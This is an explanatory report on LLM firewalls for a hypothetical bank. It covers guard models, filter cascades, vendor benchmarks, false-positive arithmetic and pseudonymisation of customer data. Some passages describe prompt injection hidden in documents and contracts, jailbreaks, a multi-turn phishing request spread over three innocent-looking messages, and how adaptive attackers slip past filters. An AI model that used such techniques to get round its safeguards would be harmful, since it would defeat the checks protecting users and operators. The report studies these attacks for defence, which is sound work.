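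Many guard models write their verdict as text, one token at a time, although they only need to classify text. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, attribute the slowness of guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters to this. Their much smaller model reads the category names along with the text and scores prompt safety, answer safety, refusal, 14 kinds of harm and 11 kinds of jailbreak at once. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces LLaDA-Guard, argues that training a guard to predict a single verdict encourages it to rely on a few telltale features instead of learning what unsafe text is like in general.

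Buyers should also check which categories a guard covers. Majhi and colleagues ran a small version of Llama Guard 3 on their jailbreaks, and it passed essentially all of them as safe. Its 14 categories describe harmful content, and an order to ignore previous instructions isn't harmful in itself. A bank that installed this guard against prompt injection would have almost no protection. For companies whose categories change often, *PolicyMem* (2026) describes Class-RAG, a method that looks up similar cases in a library that staff can update without retraining the model.

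### From a score to a decision

Someone has to decide what the firewall does at each score. The bank might let prompts below 0.3 through, show a warning between 0.3 and 0.6, hold those between 0.6 and 0.9 for a colleague to review, and block the rest. To redact a prompt, the firewall has to know which words to remove, so redaction works with a rule that finds an account number but not with a classifier that only scores the whole prompt. Human review is slow, so it suits a payment instruction better than a chat.

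If the score is the true probability p that a prompt is an attack, the bank can calculate the score above which it should block. Let M be the cost of letting an attack through and F the cost of blocking a harmless prompt. Blocking has the lower expected cost when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M). If a missed attack costs nine times as much as a wrongly blocked prompt, the bank should block any prompt with more than a 10% chance of being an attack.

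The score often isn't a true probability. Akinrele and Gowda cite earlier work showing that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so fewer than 90% of the prompts scored 0.9 may be attacks. In their own tests, detectors that ranked prompts well overall sometimes caught few attacks when they were allowed to wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless prompts. The detector with the best average result was often not the best under that limit.

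A cut-off that works for one task or company may also fail for another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tuned several filters to block 1% of a set of ordinary instructions, but the filters did not keep to that rate on other harmless text. The bank should therefore set the threshold on its own traffic, for example during a month in shadow mode. Some developers offer a strict and a lenient version of the same guard, such as the "Defensive" and "Permissive" variants of Aegis-Guard that *ExpGuard* (2026) describes.

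### Cheap filters first

Since a judge can take a hundred times as long as a small classifier, companies often arrange filters in a cascade, with the fastest first. Each stage blocks or allows the prompts it can classify with high confidence and passes on the rest. In Majhi and colleagues' design, a score above 0.65 means block, one below 0.35 means allow, and anything in between goes to the next stage.

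One study ran 5,924 prompts through a cascade of rules, a word-and-letter classifier and a small neural network. The rules settled 18% of the prompts, the classifier settled 80%, and only about 2% reached the neural network. The cascade saved money because the classifier costs $2.77 per million requests and the neural network $6.80. However, it was slower, averaging 33 milliseconds compared with 24 for the neural network alone.

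Putting the rules first also reduced accuracy. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.968 for the classifier alone to 0.909 with the rules in front of it. The most likely reason is that the rules blocked harmless prompts, just as they would block the fraud team's, before the more accurate classifier could check them. A company can avoid this by having the rules block only prompts that are almost certainly forbidden and pass the rest to the classifier.

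The more serious weakness is that the low-compute classifier can score an attack as clearly harmless. Majhi and colleagues trained the classifier on four collections of attacks and tested it on five others. It scored 72% of the new attacks as clearly harmless, so the neural network never received them. The whole cascade caught 40% of the attacks, although the neural network caught 97.5% when it received every prompt. That gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the neural network may have trained on attacks from all nine collections. Widening the band of uncertain scores that go to the neural network helped, but no reasonable band includes scores close to zero.

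Each improvement in accuracy requires more calls to the expensive model. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports a cascade that sent 43% of prompts and 35% of answers to an eight-billion-parameter judge model. In a multilingual test, its F1 score was 0.77 on prompts and 0.65 on answers. A stricter setting raised the scores to 0.81 and 0.70 but sent 62% of prompts and 58% of answers to the judge.

Uncertainty may not be the best reason to ask a larger model for a second opinion, because the larger model may be no better on the cases that confuse the smaller one. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small predictor to estimate how much the larger model's verdict would improve on the smaller one's, and escalates cases where the expected gain is large. This beat escalation by uncertainty over much of the range of budgets tested. The predictor uses a model's internal signals,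 so the bank would need a model that it runs itself.

### Filters that fail together

Companies also run several filters in parallel, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Whether this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two filters each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, an attack gets past both 20% × 20% = 4% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each filter misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

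> share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two filters each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 20% × 20% = 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, they miss 4% + 0.6 × 16% = 13.6%, more than three times as many. With a correlation of 1, the second filter adds nothing. For example, two word lists that both lack Swedish would let through the same Swedish attacks.

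Majhi and colleagues found that only 23% of the errors made by a word-counting classifier and a neural network overlapped, which suggests that combining different techniques helps. But the test attacks came from the same collections as the training data, and nobody was adapting them to the filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed let an attacker adapt to each of seven safeguards in turn, then checked whether the same harmful requests got past each. The overlap between any two safeguards was about as large as between two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguard. Much of it arose because some requests are easier to get past any safeguard. The target models were small and fairly old, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial service, but the experiment does not support the assumption that filters that look different fail on different attacks.

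Combining filters increases false alarms. If three filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block almost 6%. A second filter is most useful when it relies on different information from the first, such as the user's entitlements, which don't depend on how the attacker words the prompt.

### What the firewall checks in the answer

*Safety Reconstructed* distinguishes judging a prompt from judging an answer given its prompt. Judging an answer requires both texts, since "Yes, that would work" means little without the question. Harmful content is only part of what a company needs to filter.

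The detectors that check prompts can also look for leaked data in answers, but they need a rule for which data belongs there. The letter to Mrs Lindqvist may properly contain account number 30458812, so a rule that blocks every account number would stop a correct draft. A better rule flags any account number in the answer that wasn't in the adviser's request, since it may belong to another customer. Names are much harder to recognise than numbers.

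A word list is usually too crude to block banned topics. If the bank forbids its assistant to give investment advice, a ban on the word "invest" would also stop a letter explaining that the bank can't give such advice. A guard model is better suited to this. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* lists keeping a customer-service bot from drifting into casual conversation as one use of the four-billion-parameter model. The larger model takes its list of risks from the prompt, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, but that list covers safety risks, not business topics.

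An ordinary program can check the required format exactly and almost instantly. If the assistant passes the fee to another system, the program can confirm that the field exists and contains a number between 0 and 100. It would accept both 1.4% and 4.1%, because it doesn't check whether the number is correct.

The hardest check, often called a groundedness check, looks for claims that the retrieved documents don't support. The checker splits the answer into statements and compares each one with the retrieved passages, using either a classifier trained on pairs of passages and claims or a language model as judge. For example, the draft letter may state that the fee is 1.4% and that the bank will refund it, when the policy supports only the first statement. The firewall could then mark the second for the adviser instead of blocking the whole letter.

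A groundedness check tests only whether the retrieved documents support the answer. If the search returned last year's fee policy, a wrong fee copied from it would pass. The check can also flag a true statement that comes from elsewhere, such as Mrs Lindqvist's complaint, which appears in the adviser's request but not in the policy. The checker therefore needs the retrieved passages and the request as separate, labelled texts. This favours a library inside the application over a gateway.

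### Single messages and whole conversations

Most of these filters can judge one message at a time, so an attacker can spread a forbidden request over several messages. Someone might ask how a phishing e-mail works, then which sentence fools most people, then for that sentence in the bank's own style. Each message could come from the bank's fraud team, and the purpose becomes clear only when someone reads all three together.

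A judge such as gpt-oss-safeguard can classify a whole chat, but rereading the chat at every turn takes a lot of compute. In a conversation of ten equally long messages, a filter that checks each message once reads ten messages' worth of text, while one that rereads everything so far reads 55 (1 + 2 + … + 10). Long chats may also exceed a small model's length limit. Majhi and colleagues suggest a filter that instead keeps a running summary of what it has read, but they have not built it into their cascade.

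In a test of message-by-message filters on 500 five-turn conversations that escalated gradually, one classifier flagged every conversation, 96% of them by the second turn, while another did not react until the last turn in 71% of them. The conversations followed a template, so an attacker who improvises and has learned from earlier blocks which words to avoid would probably be harder to catch.

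## How often are the filters right?

In June 2026 Sendín, an engineer at the AI services company ML6, published *Inside AI Guardrails*, one of the few tests that run several large vendors' filters on the same prompts. Sendín (2026) sent about 80,000 Dutch prompts to filters from AWS, Microsoft Azure, Cisco and Google Cloud. About 37% of the prompts were harmful, mostly prompt injections and attempts to get round a company's rules. The rest were harmless, although some were ambiguous.

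| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 score | False-positive rate | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 73.7% | 32.7% | 0.453 | 6.9% | 67.3% |
| Azure Content Safety with Prompt Shield | 77.6% | 63.8% | 0.700 | 10.9% | 36.2% |
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.7% | 84.3% | 0.845 | 8.9% | 15.7% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 76.3% | 84.6% | 0.802 | 15.5% | 15.4% |

Cisco's filter caught more attacks than Azure's and wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts. Google's caught slightly more attacks than Cisco's but raised many more false alarms, a difference of about 90 attacks and 3,300 false alarms on a set of this size. AWS's filter raised the fewest false alarms but missed two thirds of the attacks.

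Sendín ranks the products by F1 score, which is a poor basis for choosing one. No company could use a filter that flagged every prompt, but on this set it would have perfect recall and 37% precision. Its F1 score would be 0.54, which is higher than AWS's.

The test has several limits. ML6 used default or near-default settings, so the results partly reflect how strict each vendor's defaults are. All the prompts were in Dutch, and the ranking may not hold in other languages. For example, Sendín notes that the Dutch word "hoe", meaning "how", can set off filters trained on English. ML6 also built the dataset itself, so the labels depend on its own judgement of which ambiguous prompts are harmful. Sendín's biography mentions past collaboration with Cisco, whose product came first. That doesn't show that the test was biased, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat it.

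*Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by another consultancy, Wavestone, also tested filters at default settings but got nearly opposite results for two of the same vendors. AWS's filter blocked the most malicious prompts in Wavestone's test and the fewest in ML6's. Azure's never flagged a legitimate prompt in Wavestone's test but wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in nine in ML6's. Wavestone took its prompts from a public collection, and a third of them were malicious. Because the results differ so much, the bank shouldn't choose a vendor based on either test.

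### When attacks are rare

More than a third of ML6's test prompts were harmful. The share in a company's own traffic is presumably far smaller, so a filter's precision will be much lower there.

Suppose the bank's staff and applications send 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are hostile. A filter with the error rates Sendín measured for Cisco, the best-balanced product, would catch 84 of the 100 hostile prompts. It would also flag 8.9% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 8,900. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct, compared with 84.7% in the test.

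If h is the share of prompts that are hostile, the general formula is:

> precision = (recall × h) / (recall × h + false-positive rate × (1 − h))

The rate of 100 hostile prompts in 100,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If one prompt in 100 were hostile, about 9% of the flags would be right. At the assumed rate, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08% for half of its flags to be right, roughly a hundredth of the rate Sendín measured.

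Staff would need about 150 hours a day to check all these flags at one minute each, so the bank would probably have the filter block prompts automatically. An adviser who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would then have nearly two of them refused.

By the cost rule in the previous section, with fewer than 1% of flags correct, blocking is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs more than about 105 times as much as a wrongly blocked prompt. An application that can make payments meets that condition easily, but this is much less clear for an assistant that only drafts letters from the adviser's own files.

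### Are ordinary prompts easier?

The 8.9% figure would overstate the false-positive rate on everyday traffic if ML6 included ambiguous prompts because they are difficult and most staff prompts are easier.

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* provides some evidence for this. It compares the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms, which it doesn't name. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing products. It finished the tests before 10 March 2025, so the filters have probably changed since. The tests used 1,000 harmless prompts (general questions, maths problems, image descriptions and Python code, with some innocent uses of words like "kill" added) and 123 prompts that had already worked as jailbreaks. Every filter ran at its strictest setting. The last column of the table below applies the bank's assumed rate of 100 hostile prompts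 in 100,000 to these results.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Attacks blocked on the way in, of 123 | Share of flags that would be right at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 | 35% |
| 2 | 6 | 112 | 13% |
| 3 | 131 | 114 | 0.7% |

Even at their strictest settings, Platforms 1 and 2 wrongly blocked far fewer harmless prompts than any product in ML6's test. The estimate that 35% of Platform 1's flags are right is uncertain because it rests on a single error in 1,000 prompts. The true error rate could be around 0.5%, in which case fewer than 10% of its flags would be right. Unit 42 also reports that Platform 1 blocked 65 of 123 attacks and missed 51, which leaves seven unexplained.

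Platform 3 wrongly blocked 13.1% of harmless prompts. Of the 131 it blocked, 95 were ordinary maths questions. Every platform wrongly blocked at least one code review, and all six of Platform 2's mistakes were code reviews. Blocked code reviews would matter a good deal at a company like PayPal, where thousands of developers use the gateway.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026), which compares several defences against jailbreaks, also suggests that tricky wording causes few extra wrong refusals. It reports that Llama Guard rejected 1.8% of 1,805 harmless prompts and 2.2% of 1,000 prompts from a set designed to provoke wrong refusals. However, Llama Guard looks for harmful content, so it is much less likely than an injection detector to wrongly flag innocent mentions of "ignore" or "instructions".

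### Ordinary documents can be hard

A filter also checks the documents an assistant retrieves, and it can mistake harmless ones for attacks. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 injection detectors on 7,504 harmless passages from business e-mails, educational web pages and README files, which explain software projects. At default settings, the share of passages flagged ranged from 0.1% to 99.9% depending on the detector, with a median of 3.8%. Only three detectors flagged less than 1%. These figures exclude two other detectors that flagged every README passage.

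One detector, PIGuard, flagged 24.6% of the README passages, even though they contained no hostile instructions. The passages were full of tables, badges and links, and when Liu stripped out the formatting, the rate fell to 5.6%. A company can make this improvement without changing its detector.

Contracts are harder still, because they consist largely of orders about who must do what, regardless of what other clauses say. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who work at the contract-review company Ivo AI, tested 11 detectors on 1,193 contracts, 683 from a private collection and 510 from a public one. Two detectors flagged all 510 public contracts and more than 90% of the private ones. The smallest of Meta's detectors flagged none, but it was no better than chance at telling a doctored contract from the original.

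Length is part of the problem, because small detectors can read only a few hundred words at once. The firewall therefore splits a contract into pieces and flags the whole document if it flags any piece. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of pieces and its errors are independent, the firewall wrongly flags 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of documents with n pieces. At a rate of 1% per piece, it wrongly flags 18% of 20-piece contracts. A vendor's false-positive rate for short prompts is therefore a poor guide to the rate for long documents.

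Heimann and colleagues also tried a list of five text patterns. It flagged two of the 1,193 contracts and caught about 22% of the planted instructions, and none of the 11 detectors beat it on both measures. Large general-purpose models did much better. With a prompt written for the task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 flagged no clean contracts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 1.7% of the private contracts and 5% of the public ones.

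The cheapest good solution was to have Haiku read every contract and Opus reread only those that Haiku had flagged. This caught 90% of the planted instructions with no false alarms, and it cost less than a sixth as much as having Opus read everything. The same people wrote the attacks and the detection prompt, so other attacks may evade it more often, but the arrangement suits any company that rarely receives hostile prompts.

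The bank could do the same with its roughly 8,900 false alarms. If a second model cleared 95% of them and confirmed 95% of the real attacks that were flagged, about 445 false alarms and 80 attacks would remain. Real attacks would then make up 15% of the flags, and the expensive model would have read only 9% of the traffic. The gain would be smaller if the two models tended to make the same mistakes.

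For short everyday questions, a good filter's false-positive rate is probably closer to 1% than to the 9% in ML6's test. Even at 1%, 12 of every 13 flags at the bank would be wrong. The bank's traffic also includes contracts, code and tables, for which the rate may be higher.

The bank can estimate its own false-positive rate quite easily. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, takes as its estimate the share of real traffic that a filter refused in its first week. This share includes correct refusals, but they hardly affect the result when attacks are rare. In the bank's example, the filter flags 8.98% of all prompts and 8.9% of harmless ones, so a month in shadow mode would give a good estimate without anyone labelling prompts. To measure recall, the bank would need known attacks that resemble the ones it will face.

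### The best detector depends on the test

Akinrele and Gowda trained several kinds of detector on the same 694 prompts, then tested them on three collections from other sources. A different detector scored best on each collection, measured by the average of its F1 scores for hostile and harmless prompts.

| Test collection | Best detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | A neural network that reads words in context | 0.75 |
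| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | A classifier that counts words | 0.81 |
| A standard collection of 3,986 injections and harmless prompts | A meaning-based classifier combined with weighted rules | 0.73 |

Word counting's win is surprising because the harmless prompts in that collection were meant to fool detectors that rely on vocabulary. Akinrele and Gowda think the attacks happened to contain very distinctive wording, so the result probably reflects the dataset more than the technique.

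A detector's accuracy also depends on chance in training. Each detector was trained three times, on different samples of the same data. In the collection with suspicious words, with at most 5% of harmless prompts flagged, the neural network that reads words in context caught 60% of attacks on average, but the standard deviation between the three runs was 37 percentage points. A company that retrained the same design could therefore end up with a detector that catches far more or far fewer attacks.

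They also tested a finished product, the open-source toolkit LLM Guard. It scored 0.72 on the standard collection, almost as well as the best detector, but only 0.45 on the collection with suspicious words. When limited to flagging at most 1% of the harmless prompts in that second collection, it caught none of the 339 attacks. In Wavestone's test with default settings, LLM Guard passed every prompt as harmless.

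Akinrele and Gowda ran LLM Guard with a detector from the company Protect AI, and other researchers have tested that detector as well. The share of harmless text it wrongly flagged varies enormously:

| Harmless text | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Web pages, passages of 80 to 220 words | 0.5% |
| Business e-mails, passages of the same length | 1.2% |
| README files, passages of the same length | 9.8% |
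| Whole contracts, public collection | 43% |
| Whole contracts, private collection | 61% |

The passages come from Liu's test and the contracts from Heimann and colleagues' test. Part of the jump at the end is due to length. But the previous version of Protect AI's filter flagged only 2.4% of the public contracts and 0.6% of the private ones, so a routine upgrade could have made a contract-review tool unusable.

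Liu thinks detectors work well on text that looks like their training data. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in a benchmark called BIPIA and flagged 1% of harmless texts. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 inputs from the same benchmark, though not on the attacks in Liu's test. But it caught 2% of injections in text returned by an agent's tools. A high benchmark score may therefore mean only that a detector has seen similar material before. The bank should ask vendors what data their detectors were trained on, and test the detectors on its own letters and policies.

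### Filters for confidential information

The tests so far concern attacks and harmful content. A filter that stops staff from sending out business secrets has a different problem, because secrets often consist of ordinary words. In *SafeGPT*, Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that combines patterns, a model that recognises names, and a map of the company's internal terms built from its documents. They tested it on invented prompts about healthcare, finance and proprietary company matters.

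SafeGPT caught 68.2% of the sensitive prompts in this set and wrongly flagged 78.6% of the harmless ones, and 40.5% of its flags were right. Blocking prompts by keyword did better on all three measures. It caught every sensitive prompt and wrongly flagged 50% of the harmless ones, and 61.1% of its flags were right.

The test set was tiny. The paper reports seven missed leaks, and this number and the paper's percentages imply 22 sensitive prompts and 28 harmless ones. SafeGPT wrongly flagged 22 of the 28 harmless prompts. With so few prompts, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Even 60% is far too high for daily work, but the small sample makes the comparison with keywords less certain.

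Desai and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the map of internal terms, which led the system to flag project names and similar expressions when nobody was disclosing anything. They describe this as a deliberate preference for blocking too much. At the bank, such a filter might block the adviser's letter for mentioning a pension transfer if that phrase also appears in a confidential strategy paper.

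The paper's introduction and conclusion give a much better impression, reporting 92% precision and 87% recall, and the introduction puts false positives below 12%. None of these figures appears in the main table of results, which gives, for example, 100% precision and 70% recall on the set of personal data. A buyer who read only the introduction and conclusion would expect the filter to wrongly stop about one harmless prompt in nine, but it stops nearly four in five harmless prompts about company matters.

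### Who runs the tests

Many published results come from companies with a product to sell. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of Beijing Caizhi Tech, compares the company's filter, DKnownAI Guard, with those of AWS, Azure and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard came first, with 96.5% recall. It also wrongly flagged 9.6% of harmless prompts, so even by its maker's account it would give the bank a great many false alarms.

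Other vendors emphasise the attacks they stop. F5 announced that its filter had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%, in a test by the laboratory SecureIQLab. This recall is impressive, but it means little without the false-positive rate.

Very high scores can also mean that the attacks were familiar. *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* reports SecureIQLab's test of 12 web application firewalls, some of which now also screen traffic to language models. Nine of the 12 scored 100% against prompt injection, and the weakest scored 35%. Nine web firewalls seem unlikely to be that much better than the best filter in ML6's test, which caught 84.6% of attacks. SecureIQLab probably used attacks of a kind that most vendors already cover.

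SecureIQLab has designed a test specifically for LLM firewalls, which may be more useful. Its *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) sets out 32 scenarios, eight of which check for false positives. These include quoted malicious text, like the phishing e-mail in the fraud team's request, and business identifiers, like Mrs Lindqvist's account number. Other scenarios cover multilingual and very long inputs. Testing began in April 2026. AMTSO, an industry body for security-testing standards, gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date in its listing, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026).

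### What a filter adds to the model's own refusals

Unit 42 also measured how much protection the model gives by itself. It switched off the prompt filters and sent all 123 jailbreaks to the same model on each platform. The model refused 109 and gave harmful answers to the other 14. The three platforms' filters on answers caught 9, 13 and 8 of these, so 5, 1 and 6 got through.

These filters hardly ever blocked a harmless answer, probably because a well-trained model seldom writes anything suspicious in reply to an innocent question. Adding filters on answers may therefore cause few extra false alarms. But most of the protection here came from the model's own refusals, because the attacks asked for things like hacking instructions, which developers train models to refuse. That training would not keep the bank's memo on planned fee rises out of an answer.

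### When the attacker adapts

Detection falls when an attacker adapts to a particular filter, so Liu treats the rates measured with fixed test attacks as upper limits.

Defenders of filters reply that a filter can be useful without stopping everything, because it makes attacks harder and produces alerts while the attacker is still trying. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, writes that attackers increasingly test the limits of a system's guardrails before they attack, so detecting these tests early is critical. Meiri works for Akamai, which sells an LLM firewall, but the argument is sound, though limited. It also explains why SecureIQLab marks down products that block an attack without raising an alert.

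In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic had people try to break its filters and measured the filters' strength mainly by the number of serious weaknesses found per thousand queries. This rate reflects how hard the filters are to break, which is more informative than whether anyone ever got through, since someone usually does with enough effort.

Alerts are less useful when the false-positive rate is high. If a filter catches 84.3% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker would need about six attempts on average to get one through, and about five of those would raise an alert. Five alerts among 8,900 false ones are of little use on their own.

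Counting flags per person works better. Suppose the bank's 100,000 daily prompts come from 5,000 people who send 20 each, and the security team looks at anyone with five or more flags in a day. With a false-positive rate of 8.9%, about 140 innocent people would reach that number every day. With a rate of 0.6%, like that of Unit 42's Platform 2, innocent people would almost never reach it, and a persistent attacker would stand out. A low false-positive rate therefore improves security as well as convenience, even if it lowers recall somewhat.

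In practice, false alarms are not spread evenly across users. A developer whose code reviews keep setting off the filter would look much like an attacker, so the team would need to know what each person normally does. The team also can't count alarms by person if the assistant presents only an application credential.

Indirect injection is harder to trace. If the hostile text arrives in a customer's letter, the filter records the flag against the adviser who asked for a summary. The bank would have to count flags by the sender of the document instead, and it can only do that if the application sends the filter the source of each passage.

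## How is personal data replaced before a model call, and what does that do to the answer?

Pseudonymisation, which PayPal's gateway offers for conversations, hides the customer's details from the outside model but still gives the adviser a complete letter. It suits drafting, where the model doesn't need to know who the customer is, but fails when the answer depends on the hidden detail.

### The round trip

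Suppose the bank's gateway uses typed labels. It searches the prompt for personal data, finds three items and writes them into a mapping table that stays inside the bank:

| Label | Original |
|---|---|
| [PERSON_1] | Maria Lindqvist |
| [ACCOUNT_1] | 30458812 |
| [PLACE_1] | Uppsala |

The outside model receives this:

> Draft a reply to [PERSON_1] (account [ACCOUNT_1], [PLACE_1]), who is unhappy with the 1.4% fee on her late husband's pension transfer, and check it against our fee policy.

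The model's letter might begin "Dear [PERSON_1], thank you for writing to us about the transfer fee." The gateway looks up the label, puts the name back and passes the letter to the adviser.

When the assistant also searches the bank's files, it has to search with the original words, because the complaint file contains "Lindqvist" and not "[PERSON_1]". The gateway then has to replace personal data in the retrieved passages using the same table, or the complaint file would reveal the name removed from the request. If the answer streams, a label can arrive in several fragments, so the gateway has to hold back everything after an opening bracket until the label is complete.

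The gateway keeps the 1.4% because the model can't check the policy without it. It also keeps "her late husband's pension transfer", which describes a widow with a recent complaint, so the text may identify Mrs Lindqvist even without her name.

### Finding the names

No pattern covers every surname, so software relies on named-entity recognition (NER) to find names. An NER model learns from text in which people have marked the names, then marks words in new text that refer to a person, place, organisation or date. It uses the surrounding words as well as the word itself, so it can recognise "Berg" as a surname in "Mrs Berg rang", although the word also means "mountain" in Swedish.

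Most tools combine the two techniques. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that runs on the user's own computer and applies them in order, starting with patterns. Where the type of number allows it, the program also checks each match with arithmetic. Card numbers, for example, contain a check digit, so the program can discard most 16-digit strings that are tracking codes. It accepts a match for a driving licence only if a phrase such as "license number" appears within 60 characters. A bank could apply the same rule to 30458812, since eight digits might also be a date or an invoice number.

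The program blanks out text that matches its patterns and passes the rest to an NER model, which gives each name a confidence score. It accepts names that score 0.85 or more and sends those between 0.60 and 0.85 to a second model for checking. A final step separates topics from personal details, so the program leaves "Wyoming" in a question about the state's tax benefits but replaces it in a statement that somebody lives there.

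Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding and removing personal data, and Google's Data Loss Prevention service detect personal data using a combination of patterns, trained models and nearby words. If every detector misses a name, the name is sent to the model unchanged.

### Four treatments of the same sentence

Once the software has found the details, the bank has to decide what to put in their place.

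| Treatment | What the model receives | Can the bank restore the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Draft a reply to [REMOVED] (account [REMOVED], [REMOVED]) | No |
| Typed labels | Draft a reply to [PERSON_1] (account [ACCOUNT_1], [PLACE_1]) | Yes, from the table |
| Realistic stand-ins | Draft a reply to Karin Ekström (account 71920364, Örebro) | Yes, from the table or a key |
| Generalisation | Draft a reply to a customer (a personal account, a Swedish city) | No |

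Deleting personal data leaves the task intact but removes the distinctions between people. A complaint involving Mrs Lindqvist, her husband and a former adviser becomes impossible to follow if the same marker replaces all three names. Typed labels keep the three distinct and show the model what kind of thing each one refers to. Generalisation keeps useful facts, such as the country, but the software can't turn "a Swedish city" back into "Uppsala" when the answer arrives.

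*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compared these treatments on questions that require several steps of reasoning about a long text. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 on the original text, 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 with generalisation and 0.52 with one marker for everything. Generalisation also did poorly when models drafted messages that had to keep a fact from the recipient. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that vaguer wording made these messages less useful than an invented alternative did.

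Realistic stand-ins make the text read naturally. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub, 2023) compared them with labels, matching invented names to the originals by gender and language of origin. Jathanna found that stand-ins scored 94.85% and labels 81.59% on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The measure favours stand-ins because a sentence about the wrong city still closely resembles the original, so a high score doesn't show that the answer is right.

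If the gateway fails to restore the original name, the mistake is easier to notice with a label than with a stand-in. An adviser who sees "Dear [PERSON_1]" in a letter corrects it, but may not notice that "Dear Mrs Ekström" has the wrong name.

### One customer, three names

The complaint file may refer to the same customer as "Maria Lindqvist", "Mrs Lindqvist" and "Maria". If each name gets its own label, the prompt appears to describe three customers. Jathanna's program handles the simplest case by treating a surname on its own as part of a longer name found in the same message.

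That rule is dangerous here because the late husband is also called Lindqvist. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, describes a tool that originally gave people with the same surname the same label, so the landlord and tenant in a rental contract became one party. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than a leak because the user is unlikely to notice. In the bank's letter, the same mistake could put the dead husband's name in the greeting to his widow.

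The corrected version compares first names, patronymics, initials and gender, and gives a mention its own label if it could refer to either person. The LLM may then not link [PERSON_3] to the customer, but it won't confuse her with somebody else. Once the tool has found a name, it searches the rest of the document for other occurrences, which catches mentions that the NER model missed, such as the name in a signature.

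Stand-ins can also make two people appear to be one if the software gives both the same invented name. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) tested an earlier system that did this 875 times in 10,000 documents and could restore only 72.9% of the names it had replaced. The paper's own system picks another stand-in if the first is already in use, which eliminated these collisions.

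### Dates that have to add up

Suppose the bank's policy waives the fee for transfers made within 90 days of a death. Mr Lindqvist died on 14 March 2026 and the transfer took place on 2 June, 80 days later, so his widow should pay nothing. The model can't work this out if the prompt contains [DATE_1] and [DATE_2] instead of the dates. If they are replaced with two unrelated invented dates, it will probably give a wrong answer confidently.

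The solution is to move every date by the same number of days. If the gateway subtracts 500 days, the two dates become 30 October 2024 and 18 January 2025, which are still 80 days apart. If the model writes that the 90-day period ended on 28 January 2025, the gateway adds 500 days and gets the correct date, 12 June 2026. A mapping table could not restore this date, because the model calculated it and it was never in the table.

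Elmahallawy and colleagues tested this on 97 documents from real chatbot conversations, each containing two dates. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, had to put the dates in order, calculate another date and judge whether events were in the past or future.

| What the model received | Order correct | Calculated date correct | Past or future correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dates | 100% | 100% | 73.2% |
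| Each date scrambled separately | 53.6% | 0% | 24.7% |
| All dates moved equally | 100% | 97.9% | 5.2% |
| All dates moved equally, including today's | 100% | 97.9% | 77.3% |

Scrambling the dates separately left them in the right order about half the time, no better than guessing. Shifting them all by the same amount fixed the order and the calculation, but the model still compared the shifted dates with the real current date. Shifting the stated current date too solved this. Another variant, which limits the shift so that past dates stay in the past, hid much less. It moved dates by only about 34 days and left them unchanged in 11 of the 97 documents.

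At the bank, the gateway would also have to shift the dates in the fee policy. If the 1.4% fee took effect on 1 April 2026 and the gateway shifted only the customer's dates, the model would apply the previous fee. Even if the gateway shifts every date by the same amount, the model can still misapply rules tied to the real calendar, such as tax years and public holidays.

### Stand-ins that change the facts

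A replacement name can imply facts that the original did not. If the software replaces Maria with Karl in a text that mentions "her late husband", the model may change the pronouns or draw conclusions about the couple. If it replaces Uppsala with Oslo, the model may cite Norwegian pension rules. Elmahallawy and colleagues choose invented names from lists sorted by gender and country, which reduces gender mismatches. The bank would also need a list of replacement towns restricted to Sweden, and perhaps to the same region.

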